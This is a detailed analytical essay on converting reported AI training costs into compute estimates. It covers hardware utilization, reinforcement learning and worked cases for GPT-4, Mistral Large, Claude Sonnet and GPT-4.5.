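*Mecellem Models* (2026), which describes language models for Turkish law, gives enough detail to follow the calculation. In one phase, 400 H100s trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model at 7.35 million tokens per second.

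1. At six operations per parameter, each token takes 10.2 billion operations.
2. Multiplying by 7.35 million tokens per second gives 7.5 × 10¹⁶ operations per second.
3. At full speed, 400 H100s could perform 4.0 × 10¹⁷ operations per second.
4. Dividing the second result by the third gives a utilization of 19%.

The paper's medians for this model are slightly higher, between 20.3% and 20.7%. Attention may explain part of the difference, because it takes extra operations that the factor of six leaves out. These grow with the length of the text the model processes at once. *Format-Aware Fusion* includes them, and for its 8-billion-parameter model they add 12.9 billion operations per token to a base of 45 billion. Counting them raises the measured utilization by 29% without making the training any faster. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), attention accounts for only about 2% of the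 operations, and the reported utilization leaves it out.

Recomputation, which repeats calculations to save memory, causes a larger discrepancy. *Hardware utilization* counts the repeated work, but the conversion formula requires model utilization, which excludes it. If the chip repeats all the forward calculations, it performs eight operations per parameter for each token instead of the usual six. A hardware utilization of 48% then corresponds to a model utilization of 36%, and using the higher figure would overestimate the compute by a third.

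An estimate that starts from cost also has to subtract time lost to failures and restarts, because the developer pays for that time. Beam's utilization was 21% during steady training but averaged 18% with the slow periods after restarts included. The 18% is an average over training steps, so it may still miss hours when the chips were idle. The Mecellem medians exclude time spent saving and testing the model. For TPUs, CCL-Bench divides by only the time when the chips were doing the model's arithmetic, which makes utilization look even higher.

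An estimator can correct a steady utilization rate by multiplying it by the share of paid time spent on productive training. If 10% of the hours were lost, a 40% rate becomes 36%. If the estimator has already raised the price per chip-hour to cover idle time, this correction would count the same lost hours twice.

### Measured values and Epoch AI's assumptions

| Run or assumption | Chips | Utilization |
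|---|---|---|
| Neurograf v1, five small models | 4 H100s | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3, pre-training | 2,048 H800s | 35% |
| Mecellem, 1.7 billion parameters | Up to 400 H100s | 20% |
| Mecellem, 4 billion parameters | H100s | 19% |
| Beam, pre-training | B300s | 21% steady, 18% with restarts |
| Epoch AI, large runs in general | Any | 30–50% |
| Denain and Wu, pre-training and fine-tuning | H800s | 15–35% |
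| Denain and Wu, reinforcement learning | H800s | 5–20% or 1–10% |

The first row comes from *Neurograf v1* (2026), which describes a family of Romanian language models and reports 9.06 × 10²¹ FLOP in 5,682 H100-hours. Training used only four chips, so communication between them caused little delay. Larger clusters spend more time exchanging results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an overhead of 10–15% for one common method on 64 chips, and says that scattering a job at random across a 512-chip cluster can make it two to three times slower.

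Good engineering can overcome much of this. Google reached 46% utilization on 6,144 TPUs with PaLM, a 2022 language model, according to the same guide. The older Epoch AI guide lists 25% for GPT-3 and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA.

Denain and Wu chose a lower utilization range for H800s because of the chip's slower memory and links. DeepSeek's engineers worked around the links, which carry 400 gigabytes per second instead of the H100's 900. They avoided a way of dividing the model that needs constant communication inside each server, and they ran calculations while data was in transit. They reached 35%, the top of the range, so a less careful developer probably did worse. At 23%, the geometric mean of the range, $10 million at $2 per chip-hour buys 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with 7.1 × 10²⁴ at 40%.

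The Mecellem and Beam results are well below Epoch AI's general range, but neither comes from a leading developer. A company spending $100 million on a run can save $50 million by raising utilization from 20% to 40%, so it has a strong reason to assign engineers to the problem. For such a company's H100 runs, 30–50% is still a sensible assumption. A lower minimum, perhaps 20%, is reasonable for Blackwell chips because they may be harder to keep busy. Their arithmetic is about 2.5 times as fast as the H100's, but the links between chips are only twice as fast. At 21% utilization and the September 2026 price, a B200 would perform 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, fewer than an H100 at 40%.

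All these ranges are for training runs. Denain and Wu point out that experiments use chips less efficiently, since they involve more waiting, debugging and failed jobs. This doesn't affect the conversion formula, which removes the cost of experiments before applying utilization. Converting a whole research budget into FLOP would require a lower utilization figure.

### Reinforcement learning

Utilization is lowest in reinforcement learning because the model generates its answers one token at a time. For each token, the chip must read the parameters from memory, and its arithmetic units are mostly idle while it does.

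Denain and Wu give two ranges for this phase. The main text assumes 5–20%, while the appendix, which describes the simulation in more detail, gives 1–10%. They don't explain the difference. The geometric means are 10% and about 3%, so the choice changes the estimated compute for a given amount of RL spending by a factor of about three, and an estimator should try both.

Suppose that a developer spent $100 million on a final run, using H100s at $2 an hour, with 40% utilization in pre-training:

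| Share of money spent on RL | FLOP, with RL at 10% | FLOP, with RL at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 × 10²⁵ | 7.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 20% | 6.1 × 10²⁵ | 5.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 50% | 4.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 80% | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |

If half the money goes to RL, the total falls by 38% to 46%. RL then contributes at most a fifth of the operations, so a large error in its utilization has a limited effect on the total. If RL takes 80% of the money, it contributes more than a fifth, and the same error can change the total substantially.

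A developer that says half its "compute" went to RL could mean half the chip-hours or half the operations. The 50% row covers the first case. In the second case, if RL ran at 10% utilization, it needed four times as many chip-hours as pre-training and took 80% of the money, so the same $100 million bought 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 4.5 × 10²⁵.

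## Worked case: what OpenAI's remarks on GPT-4 imply

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 without disclosing its size or training compute. A month later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered a question about the model's cost. He was in a position to know, but he gave only a minimum, and the resulting FLOP estimate varies widely depending on what he meant.

### The April 2023 remark

People had been speculating that GPT-4 cost $100 million to train. When someone asked Altman about this at an MIT event in the week of 10 April, he said it had cost more but did not elaborate, according to Kundu's TechSpot article *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*.

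Kundu's account shows that the $100 million came from the speculation and is not OpenAI's own estimate. Altman added only that the true cost was higher. Meyer's 2024 article for Fortune left this unclear. *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over* (Meyer, 2023), a newsletter dated 18 April, discusses the same event but says only that the training "reportedly cost $100 million", without connecting the figure to Altman.

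Kundu paraphrases both the question and the answer, so it would be worth finding a recording of the event, which The Decoder identifies as Imagination in Action. CTV News later quoted Altman as saying that training OpenAI's foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million. This may be another version of the same remark, so the exact words matter. "Much more" would justify starting the range at perhaps $200 million, and the plural "models" might mean that the total covered more than GPT-4.

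The remark meets several items on the checklist, since it concerns a named model and money OpenAI had already spent. But Altman did not say whether the cost covered the final training run, all the compute used in development, or the whole project including salaries. He also did not say whether the chip cost reflected a partner's rate, a market rate or something else, or how far the total exceeded $100 million. Because the $100 million figure was not Altman's own, the range suggested earlier for such cases applies, which is $100 million to $500 million.

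Altman's incentives suggest that his cost figure for GPT-4 included experiments and salaries. At the same event, he argued that the era of giant models was ending and that developers would have to improve models in other ways. A high cost supports that argument and discourages competitors, so he had no reason to leave those expenses out.

### Evidence from the Musk lawsuit

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave later figures when Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company went to trial in spring 2026. He testified that OpenAI's computing costs had risen from about $30 million in 2017 to an expected $50 billion in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026).

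Brockman's totals don't help in estimating the cost of GPT-4. They cover the whole company, including the cost of serving users, and the second is a forecast. Interpolating between them also gives an unreliable figure for OpenAI's spending in 2022, when GPT-4 finished training. Steady growth, by a factor of about 2.3 a year, would put 2022 at about $1.9 billion, but a leaked OpenAI projection for that year was $416 million for computing and data together, less than a quarter as much.

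The lawsuit is more useful for the price basis. The technology news site GeekWire reviewed documents from the case, including a Microsoft slide deck from August 2016 that described a deal in which OpenAI got $50 million of computing from Amazon for $10 million, an 80% discount. Altman then negotiated what he called a $50 million "compute donation" from Microsoft over three years. According to Quartz (2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that OpenAI received reduced prices early on and that Microsoft expected promotional benefits in return.

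By the time OpenAI trained GPT-4, Microsoft had different reasons for supplying it. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote that if OpenAI succeeded, the real money for Microsoft would come from cloud revenue. A company that expects to make money from renting out chips has little reason to rent them below cost. GeekWire reported from the trial that Nadella also testified that Microsoft couldn't build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI. This suggests that Microsoft paid for the hardware and OpenAI paid to use it.

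OpenAI therefore rented its hardware from a provider inclined to give it favorable terms. The 2016 discount would bring a list price of $4.10 per A100-hour down to $0.82, close to the ownership cost. But that deal involved older chips and a much smaller bill, so $0.82 is better treated as a low extreme. A committed rental price of about $1.50 per A100-hour is the most reasonable guess for 2022.

### Five readings of $100 million

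Cottier and colleagues date the end of GPT-4's training to August 2022, citing OpenAI's technical report. That date suggests GPT-4 was trained on A100s, which have a 16-bit peak of 312 trillion operations per second.

The conversion also needs a utilization. Second-hand accounts describe about 25,000 A100s running for at least 90 days. At full speed, those chips would have performed 6.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's compute, 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is 35% of that, or 34% if the run lasted two days longer. At 34%, one chip-hour gives:

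312 × 10¹² × 0.34 × 3,600 ≈ 3.82 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The five readings below all start from exactly $100 million. Two of them use the middle estimate of 2.2 for the ratio of development compute to final-run compute, and the last also assigns 40% of the total to staff.

| Reading | Money left for the final run | Price per chip-hour | Chip-hours | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final run, committed rental price | $100 million | $1.50 | 66.7 million | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
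| Final run, ownership cost | $100 million | $0.70 | 142.9 million | 5.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Final run, list price | $100 million | $4.10 | 24.4 million | 9.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Development compute, committed rental price | $100 million ÷ 2.2 = $45.5 million | $1.50 | 30.3 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Development with staff, ownership cost | $100 million × 0.6 ÷ 2.2 = $27.3 million | $0.70 | 39.0 million | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |

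The highest result is 5.9 times the lowest. Both treat the reported cost as that of the final run and differ only in the price assumed, so price affects the result most if the list price is included. But a customer of OpenAI's size is unlikely to have paid the list price. Without it, the remaining prices differ by a factor of 2.1, while scope changes the result by a factor of up to 3.7. Scope therefore matters more than price for a developer known to rent at a negotiated rate.

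The last reading combines a broad scope with the ownership cost, which doesn't suit OpenAI, since it rented. At the rental price, compute would have cost about twice as much, and the same staff would have made up about 25% of the total instead of 40%. The calculation then becomes:

$100 million × 0.75 ÷ 2.2 ÷ $1.50 ≈ 22.7 million chip-hours, or 8.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is lower than any result in the table. It may also be the most natural reading of an executive's remark about the cost of a model, if he is thinking of the whole project.

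Because Altman said "more" than $100 million, each of these results is a lower bound under its own assumptions. If the true cost was $500 million, each would be five times higher, and the ownership reading of the final run would reach 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With all these uncertainties combined, the remark is compatible with about 9 × 10²⁴ to 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a roughly 30-fold range.

### Epoch AI's estimate

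Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about twice the European threshold, and labels the estimate "low-precision". Epoch calculated the figure from the training hardware and the length of the run. OpenAI has published neither, so the estimate's accuracy depends on second-hand reports.

Counting operations from parameters and tokens, the usual check, does not help much here. Reports of GPT-4's size range from 1 trillion to 1.8 trillion parameters, according to Meyer's 2024 article, and one report puts its training data at 13 trillion tokens. If GPT-4 used every parameter on every token, its training would have taken between 7.8 × 10²⁵ and 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, four to seven times Epoch AI's estimate. The count matches that estimate only if GPT-4 used about 270 billion parameters on each token. That is plausible, but OpenAI has not confirmed the number of active parameters either.

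Inflection-2.5, another model on Epoch AI's list, provides a weak check on the GPT-4 estimate. Its developer, Inflection, reported that it used 40% of GPT-4's compute. Inflection had reported 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the previous version, and Epoch AI assumed that Inflection-2.5 used at least as much because it performed better. Dividing by 0.4 gives at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, and that lower bound is within 20% of Epoch AI's estimate. But Inflection had no obvious way of knowing GPT-4's compute and may have relied on an outside estimate. Also, a better model doesn't always take more compute.

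Altman's remark can also serve as a check, if the calculation runs in the other direction. At 34% utilization, 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 55 million A100-hours. The cost of those hours under each reading should come to more than $100 million:

| Reading | Cost of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | More than $100 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Final run, committed rental price | $82 million | No |
| Final run, ownership cost | $38 million | No |
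| Final run, list price | $225 million | Yes |
| Development compute, committed rental price | $181 million | Yes |
| Development with staff, ownership cost | $141 million | Yes |

If Epoch AI's compute estimate is right, Altman probably wasn't talking about the final run alone, unless OpenAI paid a high price for it. The first reading falls only slightly short. The final run would cost $100 million at $1.82 per chip-hour, and Meta put the cost of its own A100 cluster at $2.52 per chip-hour in the winter of 2021–22. The ownership reading is much less plausible, since it would require at least 2.6 times the compute that Epoch AI estimates.

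This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because three of the five readings pass and a fourth would at a slightly higher price. The utilization figure also came from the same reports as Epoch AI's estimate, so the test in effect compares chip-hours with dollars. Even if the second-hand accounts exaggerated the size of the cluster, the remark could still fit with a broader scope or a higher price.

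### The cost breakdown by Cottier and colleagues

Estimates of GPT-4's cost vary widely depending on what they include. Cottier and colleagues estimate $40 million for the final run's hardware and energy, $90 million for hardware over the whole of development, and $800 million for the cluster itself. The AI Index's figure for renting the chips for the final run is $78 million, between the first two.

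All these figures describe roughly the same training run. At $0.72 an hour, 55 million A100-hours cost about $40 million. Multiplying by 2.2 gives $88 million, close to the estimate for development. At $30,600 for each installed A100, $800 million buys about 26,000 chips, which matches the reported size of the cluster. The highest figure is 20 times the lowest because it covers buying and installing the whole cluster, while the lowest covers only the chip-hours used in the run.

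None of these figures includes staff. If staff account for 29–49% of the total, the range given earlier, the $90 million rises to roughly $130–180 million. Among the scopes that cover GPT-4's own development and not the purchase of a cluster, only the one that includes staff clearly exceeds $100 million at ownership cost. The $90 million is close enough to $100 million that an ordinary error could put it on either side.

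None of this contradicts Altman, who may have included experiments and salaries, or may have been counting a price well above Microsoft's own costs.

### The case for half a billion dollars

The researcher Yafah Edelman argued in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost about $500 million. Edelman put the cost of renting the hardware for the final run at about $60 million, but thought this figure greatly understated what a company has to spend to produce such a model.

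Companies usually have to commit to several years to rent chips at a low price. Such a contract lasts for most of the hardware's useful life, so Edelman compares it to a mortgage. The company must keep paying for the cluster even if the training run takes only three months. Edelman therefore defines the cost of a model as the purchase price of the hardware plus the staff, energy and other operating costs incurred while creating the model.

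Subtracting the chips' remaining value after training, as Cottier and colleagues do, would give a much lower cost. Edelman replies that the resale value depends on whether AI models turn out to be profitable. If they don't, the chips will lose much of their value just when the company needs to sell them. The full price of the chips is the relevant figure for estimating how much a company is betting on a new model, or how much money a newcomer would need.

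Edelman supports the total with several kinds of evidence. OpenAI's leaked projection of its 2022 expenses was about $545 million, made up of $416 million for computing and data, $89 million for staff and $39 million for other operating expenses. Anthropic reportedly told investors that the next version of Claude would cost $1 billion to train, using a similar amount of compute to GPT-4. OpenAI raised $1 billion in 2019 and $10 billion in 2023, and Inflection raised about $1.5 billion and probably spent much of it on a supercomputer. Nvidia's quarterly data centre revenue rose from under $1 billion to more than $3.5 billion over three years, as one would expect if several companies were building clusters at that price.

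A separate calculation gives almost the same answer. If 25,000 A100s cost $15,000 each, the chips came to $375 million. Edelman estimates that GPUs make up about 70% of a cluster's cost, so the whole cluster cost about $536 million.

The Anthropic figure is probably the best evidence here. At $1.50 per A100-hour, GPT-4's compute would have cost $82 million, but Anthropic reportedly told investors that a similar amount of compute would cost twelve times as much. Even if the fundraising plan was optimistic or cautious, a gap that large suggests that AI companies sometimes include much more than the training run in the cost of a model. If Altman did the same, "more than $100 million" could easily have meant several hundred million.

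The other evidence is weaker. Most of the money OpenAI raised came too late to pay for training GPT-4, because Microsoft's $10 billion arrived in January 2023, five months after training finished. OpenAI also had more money before then than Edelman counted by comparing only the 2019 and 2023 investments. GeekWire reports that Microsoft agreed in March 2021 to invest up to $2 billion more, which Edelman could not have known because it became public only in 2023. Nvidia's revenue is consistent with large clusters in general but doesn't show how much any one model cost.

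The leaked projection is a forecast rather than a record of expenses, and it covers everything OpenAI did in 2022, including work on other models and several months after GPT-4's training ended. At $1.50 an hour, the final run would have used about a fifth of the $416 million, in line with the share Denain and Wu found at other companies. The projection is therefore as consistent with a final run of ordinary cost within a larger research programme as with a model that cost half a billion dollars.

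The calculation from the cluster is sound, but it measures Microsoft's spending, while the leaked projection consisted of OpenAI's expenses. If Microsoft bought the machines, their price was not an OpenAI expense. The agreement between the two totals, $536 million and $545 million, therefore adds little support for either.

One reader replied to Edelman that the chips would also be useful for other work. Suppose OpenAI used $375 million worth of A100s for 18 months, with six months of testing, three months of training and nine months of serving users. Half the cost, about $188 million, would count toward GPT-4's development. The three months of training would account for $62.5 million, almost the same as Edelman's rental figure. The 18 months are hypothetical, but the example shows that the disagreement is mostly about how to divide the cost of shared hardware.

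Edelman estimated that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the same as Epoch AI's estimate. Putting the $500 million into the conversion formula at $1.50 an hour gives 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than six times Edelman's figure. The $500 million is a good estimate of the capital a company needed to build GPT-4, but it is the wrong input for estimating compute.

Nearly all of the gap between Edelman's figure and the $800 million from Cottier and colleagues comes from how much each adds to the price of the GPUs. Both start from about $15,000 per A100. Edelman's 70% share amounts to multiplying that price by 1.43, whereas Cottier and colleagues multiply it by about 2.04 to cover servers and networking.

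### From a minimum in dollars to a minimum in FLOP

A model that cost "more than $100 million" may have used less compute in its final training run than $100 million would buy, because the figure may cover all of development. Suppose that two developers each spend $120 million on A100s at $1.50 an hour. The first spends it all on the final run and gets 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The second spends $65 million on other development work and $55 million on the final run, which buys 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Both can truthfully say that their model cost more than $100 million, but the second developer's final run used well under the 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP that $100 million would buy.

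A minimum for compute therefore needs the smallest share that could have gone to the final run and the highest price the developer could have paid:

minimum FLOP = minimum dollars × smallest share ÷ highest price × FLOP per chip-hour

If Altman's $100 million includes staff, the share could be as low as 13%. At the list price of $4.10 per chip-hour, that share buys 3.2 million chip-hours, which gives a minimum of 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the figure covers only the final run, the minimum rises to 9.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the price is also known to be $1.50, it rises to 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Knowing both the scope and the price therefore raises the minimum about twentyfold.

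If the $100 million was the purchase price of a cluster, it bought about 3,300 A100s. They would perform 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days at 34% utilization, but only a third as many in 30 days, so we can't set a minimum for training compute without knowing how long the run lasted.

### What the remark rules out

Of these figures, the lowest that doesn't depend on the length of the run is 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost four times GPT-3's training compute. The remark therefore makes it very unlikely that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through better methods alone. It also means that $78 million can't be the full amount OpenAI spent on the model, though it may still be a fair estimate for the final run.

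Altman's remark doesn't establish that GPT-4 passed the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. If he meant the cost of the whole project, with compute priced at rental rates, a figure just over $100 million would put the model slightly below the threshold. Epoch AI's estimate puts GPT-4 above it, but the estimate depends on the reports about the model's hardware.

Altman's "more than" also sets no upper limit on compute. To reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP at $1.50 per A100-hour, OpenAI would have had to spend about $393 million on the final run. That is 94% of its leaked 2022 projection for computing and data, leaving little for anything else. The run would also have occupied 25,000 A100s for more than 14 months. GPT-4 almost certainly used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, but the evidence for that comes from the leaks, not from Altman.

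## Worked cases: Mistral Large, Claude Sonnet and GPT-4.5

Altman gave only a minimum cost for GPT-4. Public cost figures for some later models include a maximum for Mistral Large, a loose range for two versions of Claude Sonnet, and several conflicting totals for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI converted the Mistral and Claude figures into compute estimates. For GPT-4.5, it calculated a cost from the hardware, which implies several times the compute given in Epoch AI's list of large models.

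### Mistral Large

Mistral AI released Mistral Large on 26 February 2024. *Compute-intensive models*, a table from Epoch AI's database, records that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the Wall Street Journal the model cost less than €20 million to train, with a bracketed query about whether this means approximately 20 million. Axios' *How Mistral became French for AI* (2024) reported from the same interview that the model cost "only around $20 million". If the table's figure is right, Axios changed an upper limit in euros to an approximate figure in dollars.

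The price per chip-hour came from Emad Mostaque, the founder of the image-generation company Stability AI. In a social media post, Mostaque assumed that Mistral had rented H100s from the French cloud provider Scaleway at €1.90 an hour. Epoch AI adopted that price, along with the H100's 16-bit peak rate and a utilization of 30%:

€20 million ÷ €1.90 ≈ 10.5 million chip-hours

10.5 million × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.30 ≈ 1.12 × 10²⁵ FLOP

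The cost and the price are both in euros, so the calculation needs no exchange rate. Axios' figure of $20 million would need converting. At about $1.08 to the euro, it was €18.5 million, which gives 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Dividing the dollar figure by the euro price would overstate the compute by 8%. The same mistake with a cost in yuan and a price in dollars would overstate it about sevenfold.

The words "less than" affect the estimate more than the currency does. At Epoch AI's price and utilization, a run reaches the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP at a cost of €17.8 million, so Mistral Large would fall below the threshold if its true cost were just over 11% less than €20 million. For a cost stated as a maximum, the range suggested earlier runs from half the figure to the full figure, which here is €10 million to €20 million, or 5.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.12 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a geometric mean of 7.9 ×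 10²⁴ FLOP.

The true cost was probably in the upper half of that range. Mensch told the Journal that he wanted Mistral to be the most capital-efficient company in AI, and Axios reports that he contrasted its costs with $50 million or more for OpenAI's models. He therefore had an incentive to quote the lowest round number that was true. Even so, a cost of €15 million would give only 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI includes Mistral Large among 33 models that it estimates at 10²⁵ FLOP or more. It also counts 22 models that it believes fall below the threshold but can't confidently rule out, and Mistral Large would fit at least as well among those.

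A maximum cost gives a maximum for compute only if the calculation also uses the lowest plausible price per chip-hour and the highest plausible utilization. If Mistral paid €1.50 per chip-hour and reached 50% utilization, €20 million would have bought 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice Epoch AI's estimate.

Mistral also may not have trained the model at Scaleway. Lemonde's *NVIDIA and Scaleway Speed Development for European Startups and Enterprises* reports that Scaleway's AI supercomputer had 1,016 H100s. Those chips would have needed 14 months to supply 10.5 million chip-hours, and Mistral hadn't existed that long. In his post, Mostaque imagined about 4,000 H100s running for three months, which is a cluster four times the size. Scaleway says that Mistral built an earlier model, Mixtral, on Scaleway's Nabu cluster, but doesn't mention Mistral Large.

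Mistral may have rented from another company, or the €20 million may have covered more than the final run. Xataka On quotes Mistral as saying that "just over 1,000 high-end GPUs" are enough to train its models. A thousand H100s running for three months at 30% utilization would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations and cost about €4 million at €1.90 per GPU-hour. That is far below €20 million, so a run of this size doesn't fit Mensch's remark naturally unless most of the money went on experiments and staff.

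The assumed price is better supported than the assumed provider. At the exchange rate above, €1.90 was about $2.05, slightly below the $2.20 to $2.50 that SemiAnalysis found for one-year H100 contracts in spring 2024. Scaleway's *AI solutions* page later listed a PCIe H100 at €2.73 an hour, but Scaleway offers those machines for occasional use, and the PCIe version is slower.

Epoch AI's database labels the estimate "Likely", meaning a 90% chance that the true value lies within a factor of ten. That range is wide enough to cover all these possibilities. But Epoch AI also used the estimate when estimating compute for Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024. It arrived at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP partly by considering how much Mistral would have scaled up from the first model. If Mensch's €20 million was well above the true cost, the estimate for the second model is probably too high as well.

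### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Dario Amodei's "a few $10M's" for Claude 3.5 Sonnet translates to between $20 million and $90 million. In the same essay, written in January 2025, he said that Anthropic had trained the model 9 to 12 months earlier, so the right chip prices are those of early 2024 or somewhat before. He also denied rumours that the training had involved a larger or more expensive model. Had Anthropic used a larger model's output to train Sonnet, the figure might have left out the larger model's cost.

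The cost figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, became public through a correction to Ethan Mollick's newsletter, One Useful Thing. Mollick had placed the model in a new generation trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic told him that the model would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. He paraphrased both statements in a note at the top of the article.

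From the cost, Epoch AI estimated that training took between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Its list doesn't show the price or utilization behind that interval, but ordinary values for an H100 come close to both ends:

| Input | Low end | High end | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $20 million | $90 million | $42.4 million |
| Price per chip-hour | $2.00 | $1.50 | $1.73 |
| Chip-hours | 10 million | 60 million | 24.5 million |
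| Utilization | 30% | 50% | 38.7% |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 3.4 × 10²⁵ |

The low end of the compute estimate uses the smallest cost and the highest price, while the high end uses the largest cost and the lowest price. Anthropic's statement that the model was not on the scale of 10²⁶ FLOP slightly lowers the high end. It is the more useful of the two statements because it concerns compute directly.

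Epoch AI lists 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP as its single value, a factor of three from either end of its interval. A geometric mean suits this calculation because the inputs are multiplied and divided. As the last column shows, applying the formula to the geometric mean of each input gives the geometric mean of the two results. The ordinary average of the two ends, 5.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would be too high, as is the midpoint of the dollar range.

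The prices in this reconstruction are rather low for the market at the time. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, H100 contracts from late 2023 or early 2024 suggest roughly $2.20 to $3.00. With those prices the interval becomes 7.1 × 10²⁴ to 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a centre of 2.3 × 10²⁵, about a third lower. But Anthropic may pay its investors Amazon and Google less than the market price. It may also have used their chips instead of Nvidia's, which would change both the price and the peak rate.

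Epoch AI estimated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training compute at 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP using the model's benchmark scores, not its cost. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve relating scores to training compute, using models whose compute is known. It uses the curve to convert the new model's score into compute, then takes the median across benchmarks. When Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out known models, the results were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The benchmark estimate is about 1.6 times the cost-based estimate of 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This agreement mildly supports both estimates, because the two methods share almost no inputs.

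### Whether the Claude 3.7 figure includes a base model

Anthropic didn't tell Mollick whether "a few tens of millions" covered the full cost of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If Anthropic started from the same base model as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and counted only the new work, the figure would leave out the cost of the original training, as DeepSeek's $294,000 figure for R1 did.

The size of the sum suggests that it includes a good deal of pre-training. Tens of millions of dollars would have been a lot to spend on reinforcement learning alone. Companies were still spending little on it a month before the release, when Amodei wrote that going from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. The training data also suggests substantial new work. *Compute-intensive models* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was trained on internet text up to November 2024, while the data for Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended in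 April 2024. Anthropic could have trained a new model from scratch on the later data or continued training the old one.

If the figure covers only additions to an existing model, the total depends on how the money was spent. With Epoch AI's value for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the base, the total is about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the new money went on more pre-training. If it went on reinforcement learning at 10% utilization, it added only about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for a total of 4.5 × 10²⁵. Both totals are consistent with Anthropic's statement that the model was not on the scale of 10²⁶ FLOP. Including the base model could therefore roughly double the estimate, which is less than the uncertainty in "a few tens of millions".

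Epoch AI used an estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the starting point for estimating the training compute of the larger Claude Opus 4. It put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1 to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for this purpose and concluded that Opus 4 probably took between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

### GPT-4.5: the press report

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 without disclosing its size. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had called the model Orion internally. The name links GPT-4.5 to a Wall Street Journal article published two months earlier, when outsiders expected Orion to become GPT-5.

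*The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* (Seetharaman, 2024) reported that OpenAI had done at least two large training runs for Orion, each lasting months, and that both had fallen short of its researchers' hopes. A six-month run "can cost around half a billion dollars in computing costs alone", according to the passage reproduced on LifeArchitect's page *GPT 5*. The Journal based that figure on "public and private estimates of various aspects of the training".

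The $500 million figure is therefore derived, and it describes what such a run can cost, not what OpenAI paid for a particular one. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future* kept both qualifications. An AI-generated abstract of Seetharaman's article in an online bibliography omits them and says that OpenAI's runs each cost about half a billion dollars.

At $2 per chip-hour, $500 million buys 250 million H100-hours, equivalent to about 57,000 chips running continuously for six months. At 35% utilization, they would perform 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

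### GPT-4.5: the estimate from hardware

Epoch AI estimated the model's cost as part of its analysis of OpenAI's spending in 2024. It had more evidence about the cluster and the length of the run than about the number of operations, so it multiplied chips, time and price. The ends of each range are 10th and 90th percentiles:

| Input | Low | High | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | 40,000 | 100,000 | 63,000 |
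| Days | 90 | 165 | 122 |
| Price per H100-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 | $2.12 |

The cluster is Microsoft's site in Goodyear, Arizona. Epoch AI judged its size from satellite images and a third-party estimate, and thought the run probably began in May 2024 and ended in September. The middle values give 185 million chip-hours and a cost of about $390 million. At 35% utilization, those chip-hours give 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

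The price doesn't affect that compute estimate, since it was needed only to convert chip-hours to dollars. It is better to use the chip-hours directly, because dividing the $390 million by $2 gives 195 million chip-hours, about 5% too many. The compute estimate is 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP with both hardware inputs at their low ends and 4.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP with both at their high ends.

The length of the run explains most of the difference between this cost and the Journal's. If the 57,000 chips implied by the Journal's figure had run for 122 days instead of six months, they would have cost about $330 million at $2 an hour. The agreement between the two estimates after this adjustment is weak evidence, though, because the Journal's "public estimates" may have included some of the same reports that Epoch AI used.

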